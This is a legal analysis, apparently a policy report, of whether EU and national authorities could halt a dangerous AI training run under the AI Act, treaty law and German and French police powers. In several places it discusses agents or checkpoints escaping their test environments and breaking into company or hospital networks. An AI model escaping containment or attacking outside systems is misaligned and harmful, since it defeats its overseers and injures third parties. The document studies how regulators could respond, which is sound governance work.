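Bloomberg's sources offered another theory, according to Stanciuc. They said that although the Act exempts research, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be the company's failure to identify the danger and guard against it, and the escape would be evidence of that failure. The Commission would not need to claim that an escaped agent had entered the market.

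This fits Article 55 better than the official's theory does, because the article expressly mentions risks from development. It also fits the Commission's view of the model's lifecycle. But it conflicts more directly with Article 2(8), because a duty to assess the risks of a company's own internal research is about as close as a duty can come to regulating "research, testing or development activity". The word "provider" in Article 55 also still presupposes a model on the market.

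The theory is much stronger if the company later sells the model in the EU. The company is then the model's provider, and the Commission can ask whether it assessed the model's risks properly, taking into account what it learned from an escape during testing. The Commission might argue that a provider cannot assess the risks of a released model while ignoring how an earlier checkpoint behaved. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, whom Soares interviewed, suggests examining whether companies keep those commitments. The Commission can use the code to judge a provider's conduct, but signing it does not extend the Act to models it does not otherwise cover.

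A case based on a later release would come after the training run had ended, and would be about a fine or conditions for staying on the market.

### What a precedent would mean for a run that has harmed nobody

If a court accepted the official's theory, the precedent would be of little use to anyone who wants to stop a run *before* it does damage. Suppose the developer in variant A, training for the EU market, has reached day 60 without incident. The Commission could do nothing, because by its own test the Act becomes enforceable only when a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the developer then tested the day-60 checkpoint as an agent and the agent broke into a company in Lyon, the Commission could claim authority over the remaining 40 days of the run, because it treats checkpoints and later training as one model. It would still need a power to order a halt. If the agent instead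 broke into a company in Texas with no European customers, the Commission would have no claim.

A judgment accepting the risk-assessment theory would matter far more. The example run passes the systemic-risk threshold on its fourth day, and from then on a missing or careless assessment would be a breach, even if no one had been harmed. The Commission could then base a stop order on the company's duty to assess risk. It would still face the proportionality argument, since the obvious remedy for a missing assessment is to order the company to carry one out. A halt would be easier to defend if the company refused, or if the assessment revealed a danger that the company could not control while training continued.

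If the companies won, the exclusion would protect even tests that had injured outsiders, so a court would be very unlikely to give less protection to a training run that had injured nobody. The Commission could then make little use of the guidelines' passages on duties during training to enforce the Act before release. It would have to wait for a release or ask the legislature to change the Act.

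There may be no precedent. The Commission could accept promises of better security, or base a decision on models already on sale and leave the question of testing open. Pandit points out that a provider can also say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model.

A judgment would also be slow to come. Euractiv reported the first requests on 26 August, and Bloomberg reported 100 days later, on 4 December, that proceedings might follow. The example run would have started and finished in that time.

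## Using the Commission's powers under Articles 88 to 94

Even if a court accepted that the AI Act covers a training run in progress, the Commission would need a specific power to stop the run. Its powers over general-purpose models are in Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101. The Commission can demand information, test a model, request changes, keep the model off the market and fine the provider, but none of these articles mentions stopping training. The Commission would have to derive that power from broader wording. If the developer refused to stop, the example run would probably end before the Commission could fine it.

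| Step | Who decides | Trigger | Time limit | Sanction for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel | Suspicion of a concrete risk at EU level, or of a model that qualifies as one with systemic risk | AI Office has two weeks to respond | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Commission | Need to assess compliance | Set in each request | Fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the Board | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Set in each request for access | Fine |
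| Request for measures (Article 93) | Commission | Measure is "necessary and appropriate"; some measures need a prior evaluation | Provider normally has at least ten working days to comment first | Fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | Intentional or negligent breach, or refusal of an earlier request | Provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings | Collection of the fine |

### Starting the procedure

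Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, a national market surveillance authority that discovers a dangerous run can ask the Commission to act if this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks under the Act, but the Commission does not have to agree.

Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which might then approach the Commission. An overview of enforcement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website of the Future of Life Institute, suggests that such complaints could also concern models, but notes that this reading is unconfirmed. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can complain to the Commission directly.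 No such companies exist during the example run, because nobody outside the developer has the model yet.

The scientific panel is a more likely source of a warning. The Commission appointed its members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which must give the facts and reasons and a contact point at the provider. The panel's procedural rules on EUR-Lex allow members to prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel (31 of 60 experts) must approve it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. This period begins only when the alert is complete, so a request for further details can delay the decision.

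The experts may not know enough about a secret training run to justify an alert. A third of them can authorise a member to ask the Commission to obtain information from the provider, and the AI Office has two weeks to deal with that request too.

The Commission can also act without an alert, for instance after the developer's notification, which it expects by day 14 in variant A. It usually begins informally. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers available if these are not enough. Articles 91 to 93 also provide for a structured dialogue before each formal request, but this dialogue is optional, so the Commission could skip it in an emergency.

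### Information and access to the model

The Commission can request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, as the European Commission's *Article 91* sets out. For a training run, this could include the planned computation, test results from checkpoints and the developer's own risk assessment. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and the possible fines. The developer can keep training while it complies with the request.

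The Commission can gather its own evidence through an evaluation. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to check a provider's compliance if the provider's answers to its questions were insufficient. The office can also investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the panel. Investigating a systemic risk is quicker in an emergency because the Commission does not have to send questions first.

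*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to ask for source code, model weights (parameters), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. To save time, it can appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without inviting applications.

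AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that the draft gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The final version doesn't either, but it does require the access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and a provider can ask for more time.

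With this access, evaluators could test a day-60 checkpoint thoroughly but could not interrupt the run. The implementing regulation lets them modify the "system state" while they interact with a model. The only infrastructure it mentions is that used to host a model, so the developer could supply a copy of the checkpoint on separate computers while training continued.

### What the Commission can request under Article 93

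Only Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to change what it is doing. In the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request a provider to:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has led to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
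- (c) restrict the supply of the model on the market, withdraw the model or recall it.

Point (a) is of little use against a dangerous run because it leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a developer had assessed no risks, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55 but could not use point (a) to request the assessment. The Commission could try to rely on Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with it, but a court might see this as a way around the omission.

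Point (c) does not require an evaluation, so the Commission could use it sooner, but it concerns only the supply of a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines a recall as a measure aiming to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. It defines a withdrawal as any measure aiming to prevent a system "in the supply chain" from being made available on the market.

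Both definitions cover AI systems but not models. This is probably a drafting gap, because point (c) refers to recalling or withdrawing "the model", as does recital 164, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. A court would most likely apply the definitions to models by analogy.

The Commission could then point to the words "any measure" and argue that halting training is a way to prevent a model's release. But a half-trained model on its developer's servers is not in a supply chain. The Commission could also prevent the release by prohibiting it, which would interfere much less with the developer's work.

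A provider is not free to decline a measure that the Commission "requests" under Article 93, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it for failing to comply. But a fine is the only sanction. These articles do not allow officials to switch off the chips or give orders to the data centre's owner.

### Whether a pause can be a mitigation measure

The Commission's best argument for stopping a run relies on point (b), because the Act does not define "mitigation measures". Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the Commission could argue that changing the training is an obvious way to mitigate them.

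Suppose the evaluators find that the day-60 checkpoint can break out of its test environment, that this ability has grown from one checkpoint to the next, and that the developer's security could not contain a more capable version. Pausing training until the developer had improved its security would reduce this danger, but banning sales would not. The Commission could add that the danger would be greater if it waited until training was complete.

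The developer would reply that the legislature put the drastic measures in point (c), and that all of them concern the market. If "mitigation measures" covered anything that reduces risk, point (c) would seem unnecessary, since withdrawing a model also reduces risk. The Commission could fairly answer that point (c) requires no evaluation, so it would still be useful even if the two points overlapped.

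The developer's other arguments are harder to answer. Mitigating the risks of an activity usually means making it safer, not ending it. The development exclusion would make a court hesitate to read a power to halt development into such a general term. Legal certainty also requires a clear basis for a penalty, particularly one that could reach hundreds of millions of euros.

A court would be more likely to accept a short pause tied to a specific improvement than an indefinite halt. Suspending training until the checkpoints are secure recognisably mitigates a risk, whereas ending the run is a prohibition that the legislature could have written into Article 93 but did not. The Commission's chances are best if the developer has already released a checkpoint. If the model has never left the company, a court would probably reject even a short pause.

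### Commitments by the developer

Most of these difficulties disappear if the developer agrees to stop. During a structured dialogue under Article 93, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. A developer could, for example, offer to pause on day 60 until outside experts had tested the checkpoint. If the Commission accepted, the inquiry would end, and the developer would find it difficult to challenge in court a condition it had proposed.

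The Act is less clear about what happens if the developer breaks its commitment. The Omnibus expressly provides for fines when a company breaks a binding commitment about an AI system, but Article 101 has no equivalent for models. The Commission can reopen proceedings it has closed. It could also argue that a binding commitment counts as a measure requested under Article 93. The implementing regulation supports this somewhat by referring to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", which is the paragraph on commitments. The developer would answer that an implementing regulation cannot make conduct punishable if the Act does not.

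Many of the leading developers have made a related promise in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under a measure that Pistillo quotes, signatories will "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. A signatory that finds the risks unacceptable on day 60 has therefore promised not to continue to day 61. But the signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria from its own safety framework.

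Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to the code and Meta has declined, according to PPC Land. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55.

The code is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself an infringement of the Act. Signing it also does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, according to the overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signatories benefit from more trust, and the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code.

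A signatory that kept training after finding the risks unacceptable would lose that trust and would have produced evidence against itself. The Commission would still have to prove a breach of Article 55 before it could fine the company for the underlying conduct, and it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine.

### Fines

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

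The example run needs about 208 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, the computation costs about €420 million, or €4.2 million a day. A fine of €600 million would exceed the total cost of the computation, although any fine must be proportionate to the breach. A young company with wealthy investors and a turnover of €200 million would risk a fine of only €15 million, less than the cost of four days of training, and could treat it as another expense.

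Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft of March 2026, and can submit up to 50 pages plus annexes. Once the provider has the findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, or within five years of its end if the conduct is continuing. This gives the Commission time to build a careful case about a past run, but does not help it stop a current one.

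### The procedure set beside a 100-day run

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, explain how the provider can challenge it, and give the provider at least ten working days to comment before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

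Suppose the panel sends a complete alert on day 14 of the example run and everyone works quickly:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 | The scientific panel sends its alert |
| 28 | The AI Office decides to evaluate the model |
| 35 | The developer provides access to a checkpoint |
| 56 | The evaluators report a serious risk |
| 70 | After hearing the developer, the Commission requests a pause |
| 77 | The developer's deadline to comply passes |
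| 84 | The Commission sends preliminary findings |
| 105 | The developer's time to reply ends, and the Commission can impose a fine |

The AI Office has up to two weeks to process the alert, and the developer is entitled to the ten working days before day 70 and the 21 days before day 105. The remaining intervals are optimistic assumptions. A developer that obeyed would pause with 70 per cent of the computation done and keep a checkpoint trained with 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If it refused instead, it would finish the run five days before the Commission could fine it. The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic has been much slower than this timeline.

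### Interim measures and daily penalties

The Commission can act faster under its own implementing regulation, which lets it order interim measures against a provider before opening proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. In urgent cases it can hear the provider afterwards, so it could issue an order within days.

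The regulation gives only one example of a measure, preventing a model from being made available on the market. The word "including" before it suggests that other measures are possible, so the Commission could argue that suspending a training run is one of them.

The developer could respond by challenging the regulation itself. The Commission adopted it under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which authorise it to settle the details of evaluations and the procedure for fines. Neither provision mentions urgent prohibitions, and an implementing regulation cannot add new powers to the law it implements. The Commission could cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission had an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases.

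But in *Ford* (1984), another competition case, the Court annulled an interim measure because it went beyond what the Commission could order in a final decision. If the same limit applies here, the Commission could use an interim measure to keep a model off the market, since point (c) of Article 93 already allows it to request this. It could suspend training only if a pause counts as a mitigation measure under point (b). Even then, the sanction for disobedience would be uncertain, because Article 101 mentions measures requested under Article 93 but not interim measures.

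Daily penalties would put pressure on a developer while the run continued, but neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation gives the Commission the power to impose them on the provider of a model. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors for setting the amount, and the implementing regulation mentions such payments in its rules on limitation periods.

The AI Office does have the power to impose such penalties and carry out inspections for AI systems that a company builds on its own model. Under the Omnibus, whose text appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can also order the company to comply, and the penalties can reach 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, this is about €2.7 million a day, or €110 million over the last 40 days of the example run.

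If a developer training a new model already uses an in-house AI assistant that counts as a system in service, the AI Office could inspect the company and seal its business premises. But a seal may last only as long as the inspection requires, and any order must aim to bring the assistant into compliance with the Act. Sealing a data centre to stop the training of the new model would be a misuse of powers, which is a ground for annulment in the EU courts.

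### How a developer could seek suspension in court

A provider that receives a request to pause has two months to seek its annulment before the General Court, the lower of the two courts of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Only binding acts can be challenged. The request would probably count as one, even if the Commission argued otherwise, because a provider that ignores it risks a fine.

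Challenging the measure in court does not suspend it, so the developer must apply separately for suspension under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It must show that its case appears at first sight to have merit and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The court then weighs the developer's interests against the public interest in keeping the measure. In urgent cases, the court's president can provisionally suspend the measure before the Commission has replied.

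The development exclusion would give the developer a strong case on the merits, but irreparable harm is harder to prove. EU judges rarely accept that a financial loss is irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A developer that pauses keeps its checkpoint, so it loses mainly time and about €4 million a day in reserved computing capacity. It could argue that its competitors would gain a lead it could never close. If the Commission had solid evidence of a serious danger, the public interest would probably prevail.

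A judgment usually takes more than a year, much longer than a training run, so the Commission could delay a run with a request that the court later finds unlawful. This works only if the developer complies and fails to get the request suspended. The developer could instead ignore the request, finish the run and challenge the fine, which the court can cancel, reduce or increase. If the request was unlawful, the court should cancel a fine for ignoring it. The Commission also risks a damages claim if it seriously exceeds its powers.

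### Losing the European market

The Commission's power to restrict sales has a much firmer basis than any power to stop training. The Commission could warn a developer during the run that it will keep the finished model off the EU market unless the developer deals with a particular risk.

A warning is more likely to stop a run if it comes before training starts. Suppose the developer in variant A expects the model to earn €2 billion, 80 per cent of it in the EU, and that the only cost is €420 million for training. Without EU revenue, the model would earn €400 million, so a credible warning before the run would make the run unprofitable. By day 60, the developer has spent about €250 million that it cannot recover. Finishing would cost another €170 million and still bring in €400 million, so the developer would continue.

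The company in variant D trains in the United States and probably depends less on Europe. If it expects 25 per cent of the same revenue from the EU, a ban would cost it €500 million and leave it €1.5 billion, more than three times the cost of the run. The warning would not stop the company even if it came before the run started, though it might persuade the company to accept a cheaper condition, such as a pause for outside testing. The company would also know that the Commission might hesitate to impose the ban, because European businesses and public services would lose access to the model.

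The developer in variant B plans no sales, so it has no revenue from the model to lose. If it sells other models in the EU, the Commission could not lawfully make it withdraw them just to put pressure on it over the unreleased one, because a restriction must be necessary and appropriate for the model it concerns. Revenue from those models would raise the maximum fine, but the Commission would first have to prove that the developer had breached a duty concerning a model it never intended to release.

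## Turning to a Member State: national security and national law

A Member State can act against a training run in ways that the Commission cannot. Its police can enter a data centre and its officials can have the computers turned off, and neither has to prove that the developer is a provider with a model on the market. But these powers come from national statutes, most of which are older than frontier AI and all of which apply only in the country that passed them. An official must find a statute that fits and write an order that both national and EU judges will uphold.

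### What Article 4(2) does and does not give a state

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Commission therefore could not order a halt on the ground that a run threatens the security of France, and the EU could not pass a law for that purpose alone. France remains free to decide what its security requires and how to protect it.

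In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. This includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's political, economic or social structures or directly threaten its population. A model that could shut down a national power grid would probably meet the definition, but one trained on pirated books would not. Many cases lie in between, and *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a blog post from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, notes that national security is difficult to separate from public security, the ordinary protection of the public against crime and accidents.

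Article 4(2) divides responsibility between the EU and its Member States, but it does not empower any particular official, so a German mayor or a French prefect who wants to stop a training run still needs authority under a national statute.

Each state is also responsible only for its own security. If Danish intelligence concludes that a training run in France endangers Denmark, the Danish government can ask France to act but cannot give orders there. It could take France to the Court of Justice only for breaking EU law, and no rule of EU law clearly requires France to stop the run.

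### Military models and variant C

Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains a matching exclusion. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Act does not "in any event" affect the Member States' competences on national security, whatever type of entity carries out the task. The exclusion can therefore cover a private contractor as well as a ministry. The Act also does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes.

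artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the reasons for the military part of this exclusion. It cites Article 4(2) and the special nature of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. For national security, the recital adds the operational needs of the services and the national rules that already govern them.

In variant C, where the only customer is a defence ministry, the Commission has no authority during the run, because the development exclusion covers both military and civilian work. After delivery, the law is slightly less clear, because the military exclusion mentions AI systems but not models. A contractor that sells the ministry a bare model has arguably supplied a general-purpose model in the course of a commercial activity, which would make the contractor a provider. A court would probably still side with the ministry, given the words "in any event"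 and the Act's evident purpose.

The exclusion ends when the model gets a civilian use. Under recital 24, a military system comes under the Act if someone later uses it, even temporarily, for civilian, humanitarian or law enforcement purposes, and that user must make sure it complies. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes is covered from the start. Conversely, a civilian system falls outside the Act when an army uses it.

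If the contractor in variant C agrees on day 40 to sell hospitals a version of the model, the model is no longer exclusively military, and the contractor is in the same position as the developer in variant A. In the Commission's view, it should send a notification by day 54. If the contractor first considers selling to hospitals two years later, the Act will apply to the hospital product, but the training run will be long over.

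Such changes of purpose may be common. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University told Tech Policy Press that the line between civilian and military AI is increasingly blurred, and that some European companies develop military AI while also supplying law enforcement (*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*). Buying from a defence company does not by itself make police work a matter of national security.

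The defence ministry is best placed to stop variant C because it is the customer. It can suspend the contract without having to prove danger.

### National security does not switch off EU law

Governments have often argued that EU law stops applying once they invoke national security. Verfassungsblog describes Article 2(3) as the latest example of a long-running pattern in which Member States claim an area for themselves and the Court of Justice attaches conditions.

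The leading cases are about telephone and internet records. *Privacy International* (C-623/17) concerned a British law that required telecoms companies to hand over data in bulk to the security agencies, and *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18) concerned French rules on storing such data. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that national laws imposing such duties on companies fall within the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications even if their purpose is national security, according to its press release *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020). Several governments had argued that the directive did not apply because national security was their sole responsibility.

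The Court distinguished this from surveillance that a state carries out itself without imposing duties on companies. The directive does not apply to that kind of surveillance. An order to stop training imposes a duty on a company, so a government could not rely on the exception for the state's own activities.

The Court did allow an exception in *La Quadrature du Net*. A state facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may order companies to keep everyone's data. The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, though the state can extend it if the threat persists. A court or independent body must be able to review it. This is a good model for an order against a training run. A 14-day pause that the authority can renew on fresh evidence is much closer to what the Court accepted than a ban with no end date.

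Later cases have taken the same approach. According to MediaLaws' *5G infrastructure, national security and EU constitutionalism*, the Court held in *Protectus* that a measure does not fall outside EU law merely because its purpose is national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the broad exclusion in Article 2(3) contradicts earlier case law and that a future ruling might narrow it.

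The subject must still fall within EU law. *Elisa Eesti* (C-354/24) arose because Estonia had allowed a telecoms company to use Huawei equipment only for a limited time. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court, concluded in March 2026 that EU law applied because the Estonian rules derived from an EU telecoms code, according to Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026). No comparable code exists for training runs. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, covers many data centre operators, but an order based on what a model can do would not apply that directive. EU law is more likely to apply through the rules on free movement.

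### What the authority must prove and disclose

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), Ćapeta accepted that states may exclude equipment from a risky manufacturer, but not on a general suspicion alone. The authority must assess how the company intends to use the equipment and what risks follow, and a court must be able to review whether the measure is proportionate. This suggests that an authority could not justify stopping a training run by saying that frontier AI is dangerous, but might justify it by showing that the checkpoint had escaped from its test environment twice.

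Advocate General Andrea Biondi was more specific in September 2026, in a case about two companies that Lithuania had excluded from public contracts. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Conclusions de l’avocat général à la Cour* (2026), he considers that a state may let its security body issue findings that bind other authorities, but that body must assess the individual case, use sufficiently recent evidence and give reasons. The company must be able to comment and must learn at least the substance of the decision. The state can withhold classified information from the company but not from the judge.

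The opinions of advocates general do not bind the Court, but the duty to disclose the substance also appears in several judgments on individuals. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) traces it from *ZZ* (2013), on the free movement of EU citizens, through *GM* (2022), on asylum, to *NW and PQ* (2024), on residence permits. In *GM*, the Court added that a judge's access to the secret file does not make up for the person's inability to answer the allegations.

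This can be a serious obstacle in practice. After *GM*, Hungarian courts ordered the authorities to reconsider similar cases and disclose the essence of their reasons. Matevžič reports that in several of them, the security agencies found that the person was no longer a risk instead of explaining why they had considered the person one. Before signing an order against a training run, an official whose case depends on an intelligence source should therefore settle what the developer can be told.

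### Articles 346 and 347

Two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union give states more freedom to act, but only in narrow circumstances. Article 346 allows a state to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It also allows a state to take measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in connection with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material.

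The second power covers products on a list that the Council drew up in 1958, which does not mention AI models. *InsTiimi* (2012) concerned a turntable for electromagnetic measurements that the Finnish army wanted to buy. The Court held that a product with civilian uses qualifies only if its own characteristics show that it was specially designed or substantially modified for military purposes. A model trained from the outset on classified weapons data might pass this test. A general-purpose model does not qualify merely because an army could use it, so Article 346 is of some use in variant C and very little in variants A and B.

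Article 347 concerns measures that a state may have to take during war, serious international tension that threatens war, or serious internal disturbances affecting law and order. Member States must consult each other to limit the effect of these measures on the internal market. Article 347 might apply if foreign agents took over a data centre in wartime, but it would not apply to a worrying test result in peacetime.

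The Commission or another Member State can go straight to the Court of Justice under Article 348 if it believes a government is misusing either article, and the Court hears the case in private. Both articles only excuse a state from other EU rules, so the official still needs a national statute.

### Whether the AI Act forbids national bans on training

EU law can also prevent a state from acting when the EU has fully harmonised a subject, meaning that states may not depart from the EU's rules, even to add stricter ones. A developer would argue that the AI Act has fully harmonised the rules on AI.

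Under recital 1 of the AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, Member States may not restrict the "development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. "Development" seems to include a training run.

The Act's history supports the same conclusion. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, an introductory note to the Act, explains that the EU acted partly out of fear that states would adopt diverging rules and fragment the market. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the Common Market Law Review, argues that the Act's main effect is probably to displace national rules. It says the Act "occupies virtually the entire policy space of AI systems" but imposes obligations on only a fraction of them. On this view, the legislature chose to leave development free when it set no rule against it, and a state that bans development overrides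 that choice.

A Member State would answer that Article 2(8) excludes development from the Act, and that a law can hardly prohibit others from regulating an activity to which it does not apply. Article 1(2) lists what the Act regulates, which includes placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, and placing general-purpose models on the market, but not developing either. The word "development" appears in Recital 1, but a recital cannot extend the articles. Recital 1 also refers to systems, while a pre-training run produces a model.

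National law applies to AI research even though Article 2(8) requires excluded activities to comply with "applicable Union law" and does not mention national law. The developer could also argue that this omission exempts its research from national law, but that reading is absurd because it would exempt laboratories from building codes and most of criminal law.

The Member State has the better argument, particularly if it uses a general statute against one dangerous run. Such a statute regulates danger from any source and is not an AI rule competing with the AI Act. A national law that banned training above a certain amount of computation would be legally riskier. If its real aim were to keep models that comply with the Act off the market, the Court could treat it as a restriction on marketing, even though it was written as a limit on training.

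If the developer won this argument, the state could still rely on Article 2(3), since the Act cannot affect national security competences "in any event". Without a national security ground, the state would have to use the exceptions in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A state can introduce a stricter rule after harmonisation only if new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment reveals a problem specific to that state. A dangerous AI model would rarely meet these conditions, and the Commission has six months to decide on the rule.

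The Commission's view is that some duties already apply during pre-training. The more a court accepts this view, the more the Act regulates training, and the easier it is for a developer to argue that Member States may not regulate it too. If the court instead reads Article 2(8) broadly, the Commission loses its authority over the run, but Member States keep theirs.

### Which German and French powers could stop a run

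Neither Germany nor France has a statute on stopping AI training. But both have general powers to prevent harm that are broad enough to be worth trying, and emergency powers for more extreme cases.

| Power | Who decides | What the authority must show |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse: general danger clause | Local public-order authority, or the police if it cannot act in time | A concrete danger to public safety or order |
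| Germany: requisition | Authorities designated under the statute | An imminent danger to the state's existence or democratic order, or a defence need |
| France: prefect's emergency power | Prefect | Urgency, actual or foreseeable harm to public order or safety, and insufficient ordinary means |
| France: suspension of a classified installation | Competent minister | A danger from the installation that was unknown when it was approved |
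| France: exceptional circumstances | Prime minister | Exceptionally serious events and no milder measure available at once |
| France: defence requisition | President and government, by decree | A present or foreseeable threat to the nation's essential activities or its population |

### Germany

German police law belongs mainly to the 16 federal states. Hesse is a natural example because Frankfurt is one of Europe's largest data centre hubs. Section 11 of the state's Public Safety and Order Act allows the authorities to take the measures necessary to avert a danger, unless a more specific provision applies. The mayor's public-order office would normally sign an order under this section. The domestic intelligence service could supply a warning, but federal law expressly denies it police powers.

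The authority could address the order to the developer, whose conduct causes the danger, or to whoever controls the computers from which the danger comes. That could include a data centre company that is not an operator under the AI Act. The authority could also act against someone who is not responsible for the danger, but only if the danger is immediate and substantial and other measures would fail. That person could claim compensation.

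If the addressee refuses to comply, the authority can impose penalty payments, have someone else turn off the computers at the addressee's expense, or use force. To avert an immediate danger, it can also seize objects, which could include the drives that hold the checkpoints. The Commission can do none of this under Articles 88 to 94.

The main difficulty is proving a danger. German courts require a concrete danger, meaning a situation that is sufficiently likely to cause harm in the foreseeable future if nobody intervenes. They require a lower probability when the possible harm is graver. This helps an authority that fears a catastrophe, but the authority still needs facts about the particular run.

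A 2002 judgment of the Federal Administrative Court shows the limits of the general clause. Lower Saxony had restricted certain dog breeds by ordinance because it believed they were dangerous. The court held that the link between breed and danger was too uncertain, so the state had only a suspicion of danger. The general clause was not enough, because precautions that restrict people's rights on a mere suspicion need a specific law from parliament.

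A developer would cite this judgment against any order based on forecasts. If the day-60 checkpoint has scored highly on a hacking test, the authority may have only a suspicion of danger. If it has broken into a hospital's network and the developer cannot say how, the danger is concrete and harm has already begun. For cases in between, German legal doctrine recognises short-term measures to find out whether a danger exists, although lawyers disagree about how far the general clause supports them. On this basis, an order to pause for two weeks while federal cybersecurity experts test the checkpoint would be easier to defend than an order to end the run.

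The authority must also avoid a procedural trap. Under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an objection or a lawsuit normally suspends an order automatically. To prevent this, the authority must order immediate enforcement and give written reasons for the urgency. If it leaves out that step, the developer can file a lawsuit and resume training. (Orders that police officers give on the spot, when the matter cannot wait, take effect regardless.)

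If the authority orders immediate enforcement, the developer can ask the administrative court to suspend it. The law sets no deadline for a decision, which often takes weeks, but the court can issue a provisional order within hours if waiting would make its decision pointless. The court weighs the interests on both sides and pays close attention to who is likely to win the main case.

Germany's emergency laws are less suitable. The Federal Requisitioning Act allows authorities to demand the use of property for defence, or to avert an imminent danger to the existence or democratic order of the federation or a state. Its purpose is to obtain things the government needs, so a government that only wanted the chips to stand idle would have to stretch its meaning. Most of the stronger economic emergency powers are available only after the Bundestag declares a state of tension or defence, or specifically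 approves their use.

### France

In France, the prefect, who represents the central government in each department, has a power that fits better. Under Article L. 2215-1 of the General Code of Local Authorities, a prefect may in an emergency requisition any property or service and "prescribe any useful measure" until the threat to public order has ended. The harm can be actual or foreseeable, but the prefect must give reasons and show that ordinary means are no longer sufficient. The prefect can have the measures carried out by force. Refusing to obey is a crime that carries up to six months in prison and a fine of €10,000.

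Prefects have mostly used this power to keep services running, and the courts have checked that they requisition no more than necessary. During a strike in October 2010, a prefect requisitioned workers at the Grandpuits oil refinery near Paris. An administrative court suspended the order the same day because it covered nearly the whole workforce. The prefect then issued a narrower order, which the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld five days later.

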